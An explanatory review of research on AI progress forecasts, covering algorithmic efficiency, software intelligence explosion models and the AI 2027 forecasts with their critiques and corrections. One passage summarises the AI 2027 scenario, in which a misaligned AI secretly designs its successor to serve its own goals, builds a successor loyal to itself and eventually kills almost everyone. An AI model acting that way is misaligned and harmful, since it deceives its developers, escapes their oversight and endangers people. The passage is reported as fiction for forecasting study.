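Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. They call this higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. At that rate, the computation needed for a given capability halves every 4.6 months. At the threefold rate in the Epoch AI data that Crox used to check Cotra's model, it halves every 7.6 months. Over three years, the computation needed falls 216-fold at the higher rate and 27-fold at the lower one.

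The difference is large enough to change a forecast. In Crox's figures, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year. If threefold came from algorithms, the remaining 3.6-fold came from using more computation. Replacing threefold with sixfold would raise the total to about 21-fold a year, and a forecast based on effective compute crossing some threshold would give an earlier date. But the threshold has to use the same definition of efficiency as the growth rate, so a forecaster can't simply put the new rate into an old model.

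Any such estimate also relies on outsiders' guesses about training computation. If they guess too high for the newest models, they will credit computation with gains that came from better methods.

### Whether progress has accelerated

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) looked for a change of pace in four measures: the ECI, METR's 50 percent horizon on a logarithmic scale, a combined index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record, checked how well each predicted the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the test. This is fairer than choosing the curve that best fits all the data, since a flexible curve can fit the past closely and still predict badly.

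Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Two straight lines fit each of these best, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, progress followed a single straight line. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, which may be unlike the conditions companies train for. But a change would also be hard to detect, because WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

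Several curves that keep getting steeper predicted almost as well as the two straight lines. If companies found one better way of training and moved to a faster but steady trend, the straight-line extrapolations above are reasonable, and the pace might drop once companies can no longer raise spending on reinforcement learning so quickly. If progress is still accelerating, perhaps because AI is helping to build its successors, those extrapolations give dates that are too late. Data up to April 2026 couldn't settle whether the trend was steady or accelerating. In November, METR reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, close to the four months of version 1.1. This fits a steady trend slightly better than an accelerating one, though METR had changed its tasks in between.

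The three measures that accelerated consist largely of programming and mathematics tasks, where computers can check answers. Epoch AI warns that progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much.

Data from inside AI companies support the same conclusion. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer and investor Ramez Naam compared horizons that companies measured on their own employees' tasks with the METR horizons implied by the models' ECI scores. At 80 percent success, Faisal reports, the companies' horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. According to Naam, the implied horizons were 33 and 41 times longer, or about nine and six hours.

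Some of this gap may depend on whose working time was used to measure the tasks. METR found that newcomers take 5 to 18 times as long as staff, so if the companies timed tasks by how long their own staff would need, adjusting for this would shrink OpenAI's 33-fold gap to between twofold and sevenfold. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolation between June and October. A constant difference between staff and newcomers can't explain that, because it would change the length of the horizon but not its growth rate. Four months at one company is a short record, but it suggests that the doubling time for everyday research work is longer than 3.6 months.

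## Models of how fast AI could speed up its own development

Extrapolations like METR's and Epoch AI's assume that AI keeps improving at about its past or present pace. That assumption fails if AI takes over the research that sets the pace. Several researchers have modelled this feedback, mostly with economists' equations relating research to growth. They largely agree on the mechanism but disagree about a few numbers that nobody has measured well.

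### Davidson's compute-centric model

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, adds a feedback loop to Cotra's model. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of all tasks, including research on chips and algorithms. That research then speeds up, which makes effective compute grow faster.

The model needs estimates of how much effective compute AGI requires, how quickly spending will rise, and how much research it takes to improve chips and algorithms. Another important input is the size of the gap between AI that can do 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them, which Davidson uses to define takeoff. His central guess was that the more capable system needs about 10,000 times as much effective compute to train. If effective compute grew 3.6-fold a year, as Cotra had expected, closing that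 gap would take about seven years. Rising investment and AI's own contribution to research shorten that time. Davidson's median estimate for takeoff was about three years, with roughly a one in four chance of less than a year.

The factor of 10,000 is a judgement, and a factor of 100 would leave two orders of magnitude to cross instead of four. The model's strength is that it includes partial automation, so AI starts to speed up research long before it can do all of the research itself.

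### When AI improves only its software

New chips take years to design and manufacture, but a company can use a better model in its own research almost immediately. In later work at Forethought, Davidson therefore studied a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates even though the stock of chips stays the same.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. If an AI uses 500,000 tokens to do what a researcher does in a day, those chips could do the work of 20 million researchers. The group's range is 2 million to 200 million, assuming expert-level AI will cost no more to run than current models. The group includes Davidson and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, so its paper isn't an independent check on Forethought's work.

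Whether such a workforce keeps speeding up depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Let *A* be the level of software, counted as the number of AI researchers that a fixed set of chips can run, and let *R* be all the research effort so far:

*A* = *R*^*r*

The exponent *r* is the returns to research effort. Doubling *R* doubles *A* *r* times, so doubling *A* once requires *R* to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling of *A* therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the one before. But once AI does all the research, each doubling of *A* also doubles the effort available per month. Dividing the extra effort by the extra workforce gives the change in the time required:

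next doubling time ÷ last doubling time = 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

When *r* is 1, each doubling takes twice as much effort from a workforce twice as large, so the pace stays constant. Above 1, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty and progress accelerates. Below 1, AI still improves AI, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If the first doubling takes three months, small differences in *r* soon matter:

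| *r* | Change in doubling time | Tenth doubling takes | First ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | × 0.79 | 11 days | 13 months |
| 1 | None | 3 months | 30 months |
| 0.8 | × 1.19 | 14 months | 74 months |

If *r* stayed at 1.5, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than 15 months. This is physically impossible, so *r* must eventually fall. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, lower *r* a little with every doubling until it reaches zero at the limit of what software can achieve.

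They also multiply the exponent by a number *p*, which makes the ratio 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1)). This accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work and for research needing compute as well as labour. The threshold for *r* stays at 1, but any acceleration is more gradual. At their median values, with *r* at 1.2 and *p* at 0.3, each doubling at first takes 97 percent as long as the one before.

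### Estimating r from the history of AI

Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2 comes from a figure for computer vision and five adjustments.

| What the estimate includes | Value of *r* |
|---|---|
| Doublings of training efficiency in computer vision per doubling of research effort | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
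| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware that makes new algorithms possible | 1.7 |
| Improvements get harder as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

Most of these step sizes are judgements. The fall from 3 to 1.7 is based on Hernandez and Brown's study of image-recognition models, which led Cotra to underestimate algorithmic progress. The slow rate of progress it found may be more appropriate here, because it measures progress towards a fixed result instead of progress at ever larger scales. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for *r*, which gives about a 60 percent chance that *r* starts above 1.

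In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Epoch AI, 2025), Ho and Whitfill estimated *r* for three fields. They measured research effort by the number of papers in each field and compared its growth with the growth of software efficiency. Their central estimates fall between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 percent intervals are 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, so only the language-model interval lies entirely above 1. Erdil and colleagues had earlier estimated 0.83 for chess programs.

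Papers are a poor measure of effort because ideas cross between fields. For example, language models use residual connections, which owe much to computer vision. If academic research has grown more slowly than research at AI companies, counting all of it would show slower growth in effort and raise the estimate of *r*.

Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring effort by OpenAI's staff and compute. On a natural-log scale, staff grew by about 0.85 a year and compute spending by 1.3. They weighted compute at two thirds, its approximate share of research spending, which implies that effort grew by about 1.15 a year. Software efficiency grew by about 1.1, so *r* is 1.1 ÷ 1.15, or just under 1. Changing the measure of effort therefore lowers the central estimate for language models from 1.9 to below the threshold of 1.

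### How much progress would fit into a year

Even if *r* is below 1, progress could be very fast for a while, because full automation would suddenly increase research labour. Davidson and Houlden simulated a company that replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. This is 900 times as much labour, but the systems would duplicate some work and share the same chips. A survey of five AI researchers implied that software progress would become 10 or 28 times faster, depending on how the interviewer asked, and a simple economic model gave 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8 and a range of 2 to 32, partly because earlier AI systems would already have found some of the easiest improvements.

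They also had to guess how far software can improve. They assumed that training the first AI able to automate AI research takes 10²⁸ FLOP, 10,000 times the central estimate of the computation a human brain performs while growing up. Better data and learning methods could also improve on human learning, so they estimated that software could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before reaching its limit. They call this limit a "massive remaining uncertainty".

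| AI progress at the recent pace | Chance it fits into one year | Chance it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

Three years of progress is about the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so ten years of progress from software alone would require a ten-billion-fold improvement, which may be more than software can improve. For the same reason, Davidson and Houlden think fitting thirty years of progress into one year would require a new kind of AI.

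Much of the 60 percent comes from the initial jump. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so making software progress eight times faster makes overall AI progress about four times faster, even with no growth in compute. The value of *r* then determines how long that pace lasts. They estimated about a 20 percent chance of an explosion faster than the median forecast behind the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*.

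Chan and colleagues calculate how progress would accelerate without an initial jump. They use the average of Ho and Whitfill's estimates, an *r* of about 1.4, and find that each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster within about a year and a half.

That result assumes that doubling the research workforce makes progress 2.6 times faster, whereas growth models usually assume that it less than doubles the pace. In Davidson and Houlden's median case, doubling the workforce makes progress only 1.2 times faster. With that figure and the same *r*, a tenfold acceleration would take about six years and require software to improve a trillionfold. Forecasters who agree that *r* is above 1 can therefore still disagree about whether progress would become explosive.

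### Experiments that need more compute

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use chips. Ho and Whitfill show how much this could matter with a standard formula from economics:

research input = labour^(1/3) × compute^(2/3)

If compute is fixed, doubling the AI workforce raises research input by only 26 percent, which cuts the effective value of *r* by two thirds. The central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 then fall to 0.4 to 0.6, and AI progress slows down after automation.

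Davidson and Houlden reduced their estimate for the same reason, but only by a quarter, from 4 to 3. They argue that the most useful experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Those runs have grown along with the supply of chips, so the number of such experiments researchers can do each year has never risen much, yet software has kept improving. They also think improving a model after its main training run depends less on large experiments. These are reasonable arguments for a smaller reduction, but they don't establish that a quarter is right.

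The formula may itself be too generous, because it lets labour make up for scarce compute without limit. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out a version in which it can't. The maximum speed-up from unlimited AI labour is:

(compute's initial weight)^(1/ρ)

Here ρ measures how easily labour replaces compute, and negative values mean that both are needed. If compute starts with half the weight and ρ is −0.2, the maximum speed of progress is 0.5^(−5), or about 30 times the present pace. Progress would eventually stop accelerating, but a company could first make decades of software progress in a few years. If ρ is −1, the maximum is only twice the present pace.

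Epoch AI's staff wrote that they knew of no good estimate of this parameter for AI research. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate it in 2025, and their results range from almost no substitution to easy substitution. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a software explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient software doesn't remove this obstacle on its own. It lets experiments run on less compute, but it also makes the largest training runs more powerful, so the experiments needed to inform those runs grow too.

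Researchers already extrapolate from small experiments to large models, and AI might learn to do this much better. But nobody has shown how often small experiments miss the techniques that matter most.

### Tasks that resist automation

The derivation of *r* assumes that AI already does all AI research and that more copies of an AI can make up for lower ability. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that by the second assumption, enough first-year computer science students could outperform Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much research a given amount of compute produces on those tasks.

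In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If AI becomes ever cheaper to run but still can't choose experiments, projects pile up waiting for people to choose them. If AI learns to do more tasks but doesn't get cheaper to run, the company spreads the same amount of AI labour over more work. Each kind of progress has its own version of *r*, and the lower one determines whether progress accelerates:

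efficiency returns = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 1.07

Here 0.92 is the yearly growth of efficiency and 0.86 is that of research staff, both on a natural-log scale. To calculate capability returns, Tadepalli combined METR's time horizons with the lengths of its tasks and estimated that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the research work people still do. After adjusting for the horizon growth that comes from extra compute, he got 3.45.

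Both figures are above 1, but the efficiency figure is only just above it. When Tadepalli varied all the inputs across their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations. In another 37 percent, capability improved fast enough but efficiency didn't. He warns against reading the 49 percent as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too weak to support such an estimate.

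The sources disagree most about efficiency. Dividing each estimate by the growth of research staff shows how much depends on the choice:

| Source of the efficiency estimate | Improvement per year | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|
| Gains in language models that don't depend on scale | 1.1-fold | 0.1 |
| Computer vision | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Training of language models | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Cost of running open models at a fixed score | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |

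The last measure is closest to what Tadepalli needs, since the cost of running AI determines how many AI researchers a company can have. The lowest figure comes from retraining older designs. Efficiency rose roughly 7,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, and all but a factor of 2.6 of that gain came from changes that help more as training runs get larger. If researchers find no more such changes once compute stops growing, a software explosion is very unlikely. But such changes would still help at the scale companies have already reached, so the figure of 0.1 is probably too pessimistic.

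The capability estimate is less certain than its size suggests. It assumes that METR's tasks are representative of AI research, even though AI does worse at research that needs judgement, and that tasks differ in difficulty only by how long they take people. The model also leaves out limits on experimental compute, which would make an explosion harder. It may understate the effect of superhuman research judgement, which it treats as just another gain in efficiency.

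In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a 2026 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues study a wider feedback loop, in which progress in one field can raise the productivity of research in others. For example, better software helps engineers design chips, and those chips run more AI researchers. As Chan and colleagues summarise it, automation that advances fast enough in both software and hardware could in principle cause an explosion even while some tasks still need people. This weakens the claim that a few tasks that resist automation must stop the process, but building chips takes much longer than changing software, so it also suggests a slower explosion. Nobody has data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate.

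### The time each generation takes

Large training runs can last three months or more, and an AI can't use its successor's abilities until the successor exists. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that this delay changes the mathematics. Equations like the one for *r* treat improvement as continuous, so AI benefits from each gain immediately. When *r* is 1.5, they imply infinitely many doublings within 15 months, which is only enough time for five successive three-month training runs.

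Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time. Infinite growth in a finite time is possible only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If it has a minimum, capability can't reach infinity by any fixed date, however much each generation improves on the last. Ord expects a minimum. Progress would then speed up as AI replaced people and shortened the loop, continue at a steady and much faster exponential rate, and finally level off.

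Because the loop can only get so short, progress can't become infinitely fast, but it could still be fast enough to be a practical concern. Ord notes that AI research going ten times faster would deliver a decade of progress every year, even without an explosion in the mathematical sense. If *r* measured today is above 1 over a few years, that is some evidence for continued acceleration, but progress could still slow once the loop can't get any shorter.

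Companies can partly avoid the wait by improving an existing model through further training or better tools, which can take far less time than a new training run. Gains in training efficiency also help, since a run that needs half the compute can finish in half the time. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their model of AI progress in which companies use some of their software gains to shorten training, and their broad conclusions held. But companies may soon run out of small changes to make to an existing model, and Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much either method can help.

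### Data and feedback from the world

The internet is growing too slowly to supply the text that current trends will require after 2028, and people may not be able to write useful examples for AI that knows more than they do. Reinforcement learning avoids these problems in mathematics and programming. AI research has some of the same advantages, because an AI can change a training method, train a model with it and check whether the model scores better.

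An AI that improves itself against tests inside a data centre could become extremely good at those tests without getting much better at work outside the data centre. Chan and colleagues make a narrower version of this argument about fields such as biology, where feedback is slow, noisy or expensive. An intelligence explosion could therefore produce AI that is far better than people at programming and AI research, while its progress in medicine still had to wait for laboratory results. Forecasts that convert effective compute directly into general ability do not account for this difference.

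### Measurements that would narrow the range

In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than knowing all the other inputs combined. An explosion occurred in 85 percent of the simulations in the fastest fifth for efficiency progress and in none of those in the slowest fifth. The useful measurements are how quickly the compute needed to run a leading model at a fixed level of performance falls, and how additional research changes that rate.

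Experiments could help with the dispute over compute. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they improve the software. Other experiments could test whether algorithms discovered in small training runs still work in large ones, and how much of past software progress came from better data. The role of data matters because data may be harder for AI to improve without outside help. One reader of their proposal doubted that such experiments would add much to existing machine-learning research, and preferred to study the limitations, such as needing many examples, that stop AI from doing particular research tasks.

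Companies already have some of the other figures. Chan and colleagues want them to report how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI researchers, and Ord wants them to report generation times. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent groups test the assumptions of takeoff models and compare the models' predictions with what happens, much as other groups do for climate models. Sarma and colleagues also suggest that governments reconsider longer timelines if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research.

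In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI could keep accelerating its own progress without more staff or compute. Chan and colleagues conclude from this analysis that productivity gains hadn't reached that point, but that gains from newer systems were probably getting close. Measurements inside companies, such as METR's study of research speed at Anthropic, can test this more directly than historical estimates of *r*. Tests at the largest scale are harder to arrange because, as Ho and Whitfill point out, testing whether an algorithm works in a frontier training run requires enough compute for such a run.

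## AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents its forecast as a story, whereas models of AI research usually end in a growth rate or a probability. The story follows a fictional American company month by month as it automates its own research and builds superintelligence before the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean wrote it with Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and made the draft more readable. They also published the forecasts behind the story's dates, and most of the technical argument since has been about those forecasts.

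The team wrote the scenario by starting in the present and repeatedly asking what would happen next. Several times, they reached an ending, threw the draft away and began again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out how a situation might develop, and on comments from more than 100 people.

### From coding agents to superintelligence

OpenBrain, the company in the story, focuses on building AI that is good at AI research, because faster research would keep it ahead of its rivals. Each system then helps build the next.

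| Date in the story | System | Ability | Speed of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Codes well if someone splits the work into small pieces | 1.5 times normal |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Runs experiments almost as well as the best engineers | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Codes better than any human, faster and more cheaply | 4 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Does AI research better than any human | 50 times |

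In March 2027 of the scenario, OpenBrain runs enough copies of Agent-3 to match 50,000 of the best human coder, each working 30 times as fast. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that this only quadruples the pace of algorithmic progress, because experiments still need chips and extra coding helps less and less. Agent-3 also lacks research taste, the judgement to choose good questions and experiments, and most of the later acceleration comes after AI acquires it.

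In the AI 2027 scenario, China steals Agent-2 in February 2027. After that, the US and Chinese governments each fear that slowing down would let the other win. By September, Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning it has goals its developers didn't intend, and it plans to design its successor to serve those goals. After a leak to the press, a committee of executives and officials votes on whether to keep using Agent-4.

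The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee votes to continue, Agent-4 builds a successor loyal to Agent-4, and AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the company shuts Agent-4 down and builds systems whose reasoning people can read. These become a superintelligence that obeys the committee, and the United States makes a deal with China's misaligned AI. The team wrote the race ending first and added the other to show a more hopeful outcome, but doesn't recommend either.

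A story as detailed as AI 2027 is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland agreed that many of the events were individually unlikely and said the team had tried to get the most important points right.

### Why the story is set in 2027

The AI 2027 team considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their medians were later. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when they began writing. Further modelling and new evidence moved it to 2028, and the team decided not to rewrite the story. In the story, Agent-3 reaches a coding milestone in March 2027, while Lifland's median for that milestone was 2030.

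A forecast's most likely year can come well before its median, because many small chances spread over later decades can add up to more than half the total even if no single later year is as likely as 2027. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* gives Lifland's range for the milestone as 2026 to beyond 2050. A footnote on the original website gave the later median, but the front page had no prominent explanation until November 2025.

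### The calculation behind the dates

The AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* estimates when a company will have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two methods extrapolates the trend in METR's time horizons at an 80 percent success rate. It starts from a 15-minute horizon in early 2025, and the first doubling takes 4.5 months.

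The forecasters disagreed widely about how long a horizon a superhuman coder needs. Lifland chose ten years of human work and his co-forecaster Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half. They gave about 45 percent weight to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. On that curve, the wait for *n* doublings is:

wait = 4.5 months × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1

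| Horizon required | Doublings needed | Wait if doubling time is constant | Wait on the superexponential curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

The disputed values for the required horizon give forecasts that differ by more than two years if the doubling time is constant, but by only eight months on the superexponential curve. The choice of curve therefore matters more than the choice of required horizon.

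The model then shortens the wait further to account for AI speeding up research along the way. It assumes that AI sped up algorithmic progress by a factor of about 1.1 in 2025 and that a superhuman coder would speed it up by a factor of 8.5, in Lifland's median case. This speedup applies to only half of AI progress, because the other half comes from adding chips.

The forecasters use a similar calculation to date the advances that follow the superhuman coder. They estimate how long people alone would need for the next advance and divide that time by the research speed-up. For example, an advance that would take people four years would take less than five months at ten times the speed.

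The second method, which the authors preferred, estimates when AI will match the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's benchmark of AI research engineering. It then adds time for each gap between the benchmark and real work, such as handling larger codebases. With Lifland's inputs, the median date for a superhuman coder was August 2027 under the first method and December 2028 under the second. Forecasters at the company FutureSearch used the second method with their own inputs and got 2032.

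### A curve that reaches infinity

In June 2025, the physicist and blogger titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, examined the equations and the code. The main target was the superexponential curve. If every doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period:

4.5 months ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite around the start of 2029, whatever horizon AI has today. One reader tested this by changing the starting horizon in the simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

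The 10 percent figure was a judgement, and the original simulations didn't vary it. If the forecasters had chosen 5 percent, the horizon would have become infinite after 90 months instead of 45, and at 15 percent it would have taken 30 months.

METR's 11 data points were too few to show which growth curve was correct. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to them, each with three parameters, and both matched about equally well. By 2030, one gives an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Other curves, each with a plausible argument behind it, put the arrival of a superhuman coder anywhere from 2026 to never.

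The second method also depended less on data than it seemed to. Its write-up showed a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves. The fitted curve put human-level scores between early 2026 and early 2027, while Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031. *Comments on AI 2027* criticizes this approach more generally because people are bad at listing the abilities a job requires and tend to discover more once AI closes the known gaps.

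A widely shared graph caused further confusion. It showed METR's data alongside a steep curve that Alexander described as the scenario's prediction. But Lifland had drawn the curve as a rough illustration, separately from the forecasting model. The graph's first version also left out the two earliest AI models, which fit the curve less well.

### What the authors defended and what they corrected

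The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, from December 2025, defends the superexponential curve with two arguments. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, so if such an AI is possible, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. Long tasks also depend heavily on a few general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that can manage a one-year project may need little more skill to manage a two-year one.

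The first argument is sound if AI will eventually outperform people at every length of task, but it doesn't show when the acceleration begins. Horizons could double at a steady rate until AI can do projects lasting months, and only then start doubling faster. Lifland himself suspects the effect becomes large somewhere between tasks that take weeks and tasks that take months, and he thinks the model's curve is too steep for short tasks. The second argument is plausible, but no one has tested AI on enough long projects to check it.

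The authors also answered the nanosecond experiment. They tie the doubling time to how capable AI is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time. This makes the curve coherent, but it also makes the forecast depend mainly on the current doubling time and the rate at which it shrinks, and the second number is mostly guesswork.

On other points, titotal was right. The code made an error in raising the research speed-up from 1.1 to 8.5. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the model had AI making algorithmic progress 3.1 times as fast, but Lifland had intended 1.9. Projected back in time, the faulty code implied that AI progress was about two thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022, a far larger increase than the forecasters attributed to AI tools.

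Correcting that error alone moved the median nine months later. All the changes prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, plus a few of the authors' own, moved the first method's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 percent to about 30 percent. The AI Futures Project paid each critic $500 and apologised for the graph.

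A two-year correction is large for a forecast whose original median was a little over two years away. 2027 is still a serious possibility, which is all the scenario depended on, but the correction shows that the original median was much less precise than it appeared.

The two sides also disagree about whether anyone should use such a model. titotal objects to people basing life decisions on it, and recommends plans that would work under almost any timeline. Lifland replies that many decisions involve a timeline anyway. Someone who spends years and a lot of money on law school is betting that lawyers will still have work afterwards, even if they never put a number on it. *The practical value of flawed models* accepts the criticisms of the curve but defends the use of imperfect models. Lifland's reply is a good reason to make forecasts, but it doesn't justify relying on one curve when several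 others fit the same data.

### The AI Futures Model

At the end of December 2025, the project published a new simulation, the AI Futures Model, which covers both timelines and takeoff. It uses these milestones:

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | A company would sooner lose its human software engineers than its coding AI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would prefer AI researchers alone to the best human researchers without AI |
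| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | AI is far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The Automated Coder is a slightly easier milestone than the superhuman coder. When the authors talk about their forecasts for AGI, they mean TED-AI.

To estimate when an Automated Coder will arrive, the forecaster chooses the time horizon it would need, and the model calculates how much more effective compute would take AI from today's horizon to that one. The model keeps the superexponential curve, but each doubling of the horizon now needs a median of 8 percent fewer additional orders of magnitude of effective compute than the one before. The arrival date then depends on how quickly companies add chips and improve their software.

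Software improves through experiments. More coding labour lets a company run more of them, up to the limit set by its chips, and better research taste makes each one more useful. In August 2026, Lifland's median estimate was that researchers with the best taste make about four times as much progress as those with median taste. As effective compute grows, AI does more of the coding and its research taste improves. Both changes speed up software research, which raises effective compute further, but each new improvement is harder to find.

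An Automated Coder therefore doesn't guarantee a fast takeoff. Once coding is automated, the number of experiments depends mainly on chips, and further acceleration has to come from choosing better experiments. A Superhuman AI Researcher could follow within months if AI is already close to the best humans at choosing experiments when it automates coding, but the gap could last for years if that skill stays hard to train.

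The new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the earlier one, mainly because AI speeds up research much less before that point in the new model. The old code used a threefold speed-up at the halfway point. The forecasters had also raised their estimate of the time horizon's current doubling time from 4.5 months to about 5.5.

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's own forecasts changed less than the model's. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to late 2029, and Lifland's from 2030 to early 2032. Lifland's 2025 forecast was already later than his model's, partly because he suspected the model had mistakes he hadn't found.

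### April 2026: faster progress in coding

Three months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the forecasts earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI moved about a year and a half earlier.

They had switched to METR's larger task set and added results for newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Both sources suggested that the fast trend since 2024 was continuing, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder needed, from three years of human work to one.

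A simplified calculation shows which of Kokotajlo's two changes mattered more. It starts from an 80 percent time horizon of one hour, assumes each doubling takes 8 percent less time than the last, and ignores AI's contribution to research.

| Kokotajlo's inputs | Wait for an Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| December: doubling in 5.5 months, three-year horizon required | 45 months |
| Only the required horizon changes | 41 months |
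| Only the doubling time changes | 32 months |
| April: doubling in 4 months, one-year horizon required | 30 months |

Most of the change therefore came from the doubling time, for which METR provides data. The required horizon, which is almost entirely a matter of judgement, made little difference because the last few doublings on a superexponential curve are so quick.

The forecasters gave some weight to evidence from outside the model, such as rapid growth in sales of coding agents. They also noted that some researchers they respect at AI companies had even shorter timelines for automated AI research.

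### August 2026: coding uplift and revenue

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wanted to depend less on time horizons. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that no one knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The disputed superexponential curve can also change the answer enormously. They added two other ways to set the effective compute required and combined the results.

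The one they trust most is coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no benefit, so the authors assume that the amount above 1 grows exponentially. In the simplest version:

wait = doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which is about 4.2 doublings. That takes 21 months and gives a date of May 2028.

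Uplift has a clearer finishing line than the time horizon, but present uplift is much harder to measure. A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considers too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's employees gave an average of 4. Applying each figure to August 2026, and keeping Kokotajlo's other estimates, gives very different dates:

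| Present uplift | Basis | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Bottom of METR's range | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | Top of METR's range | Spring 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic employees' average | Autumn 2027 |

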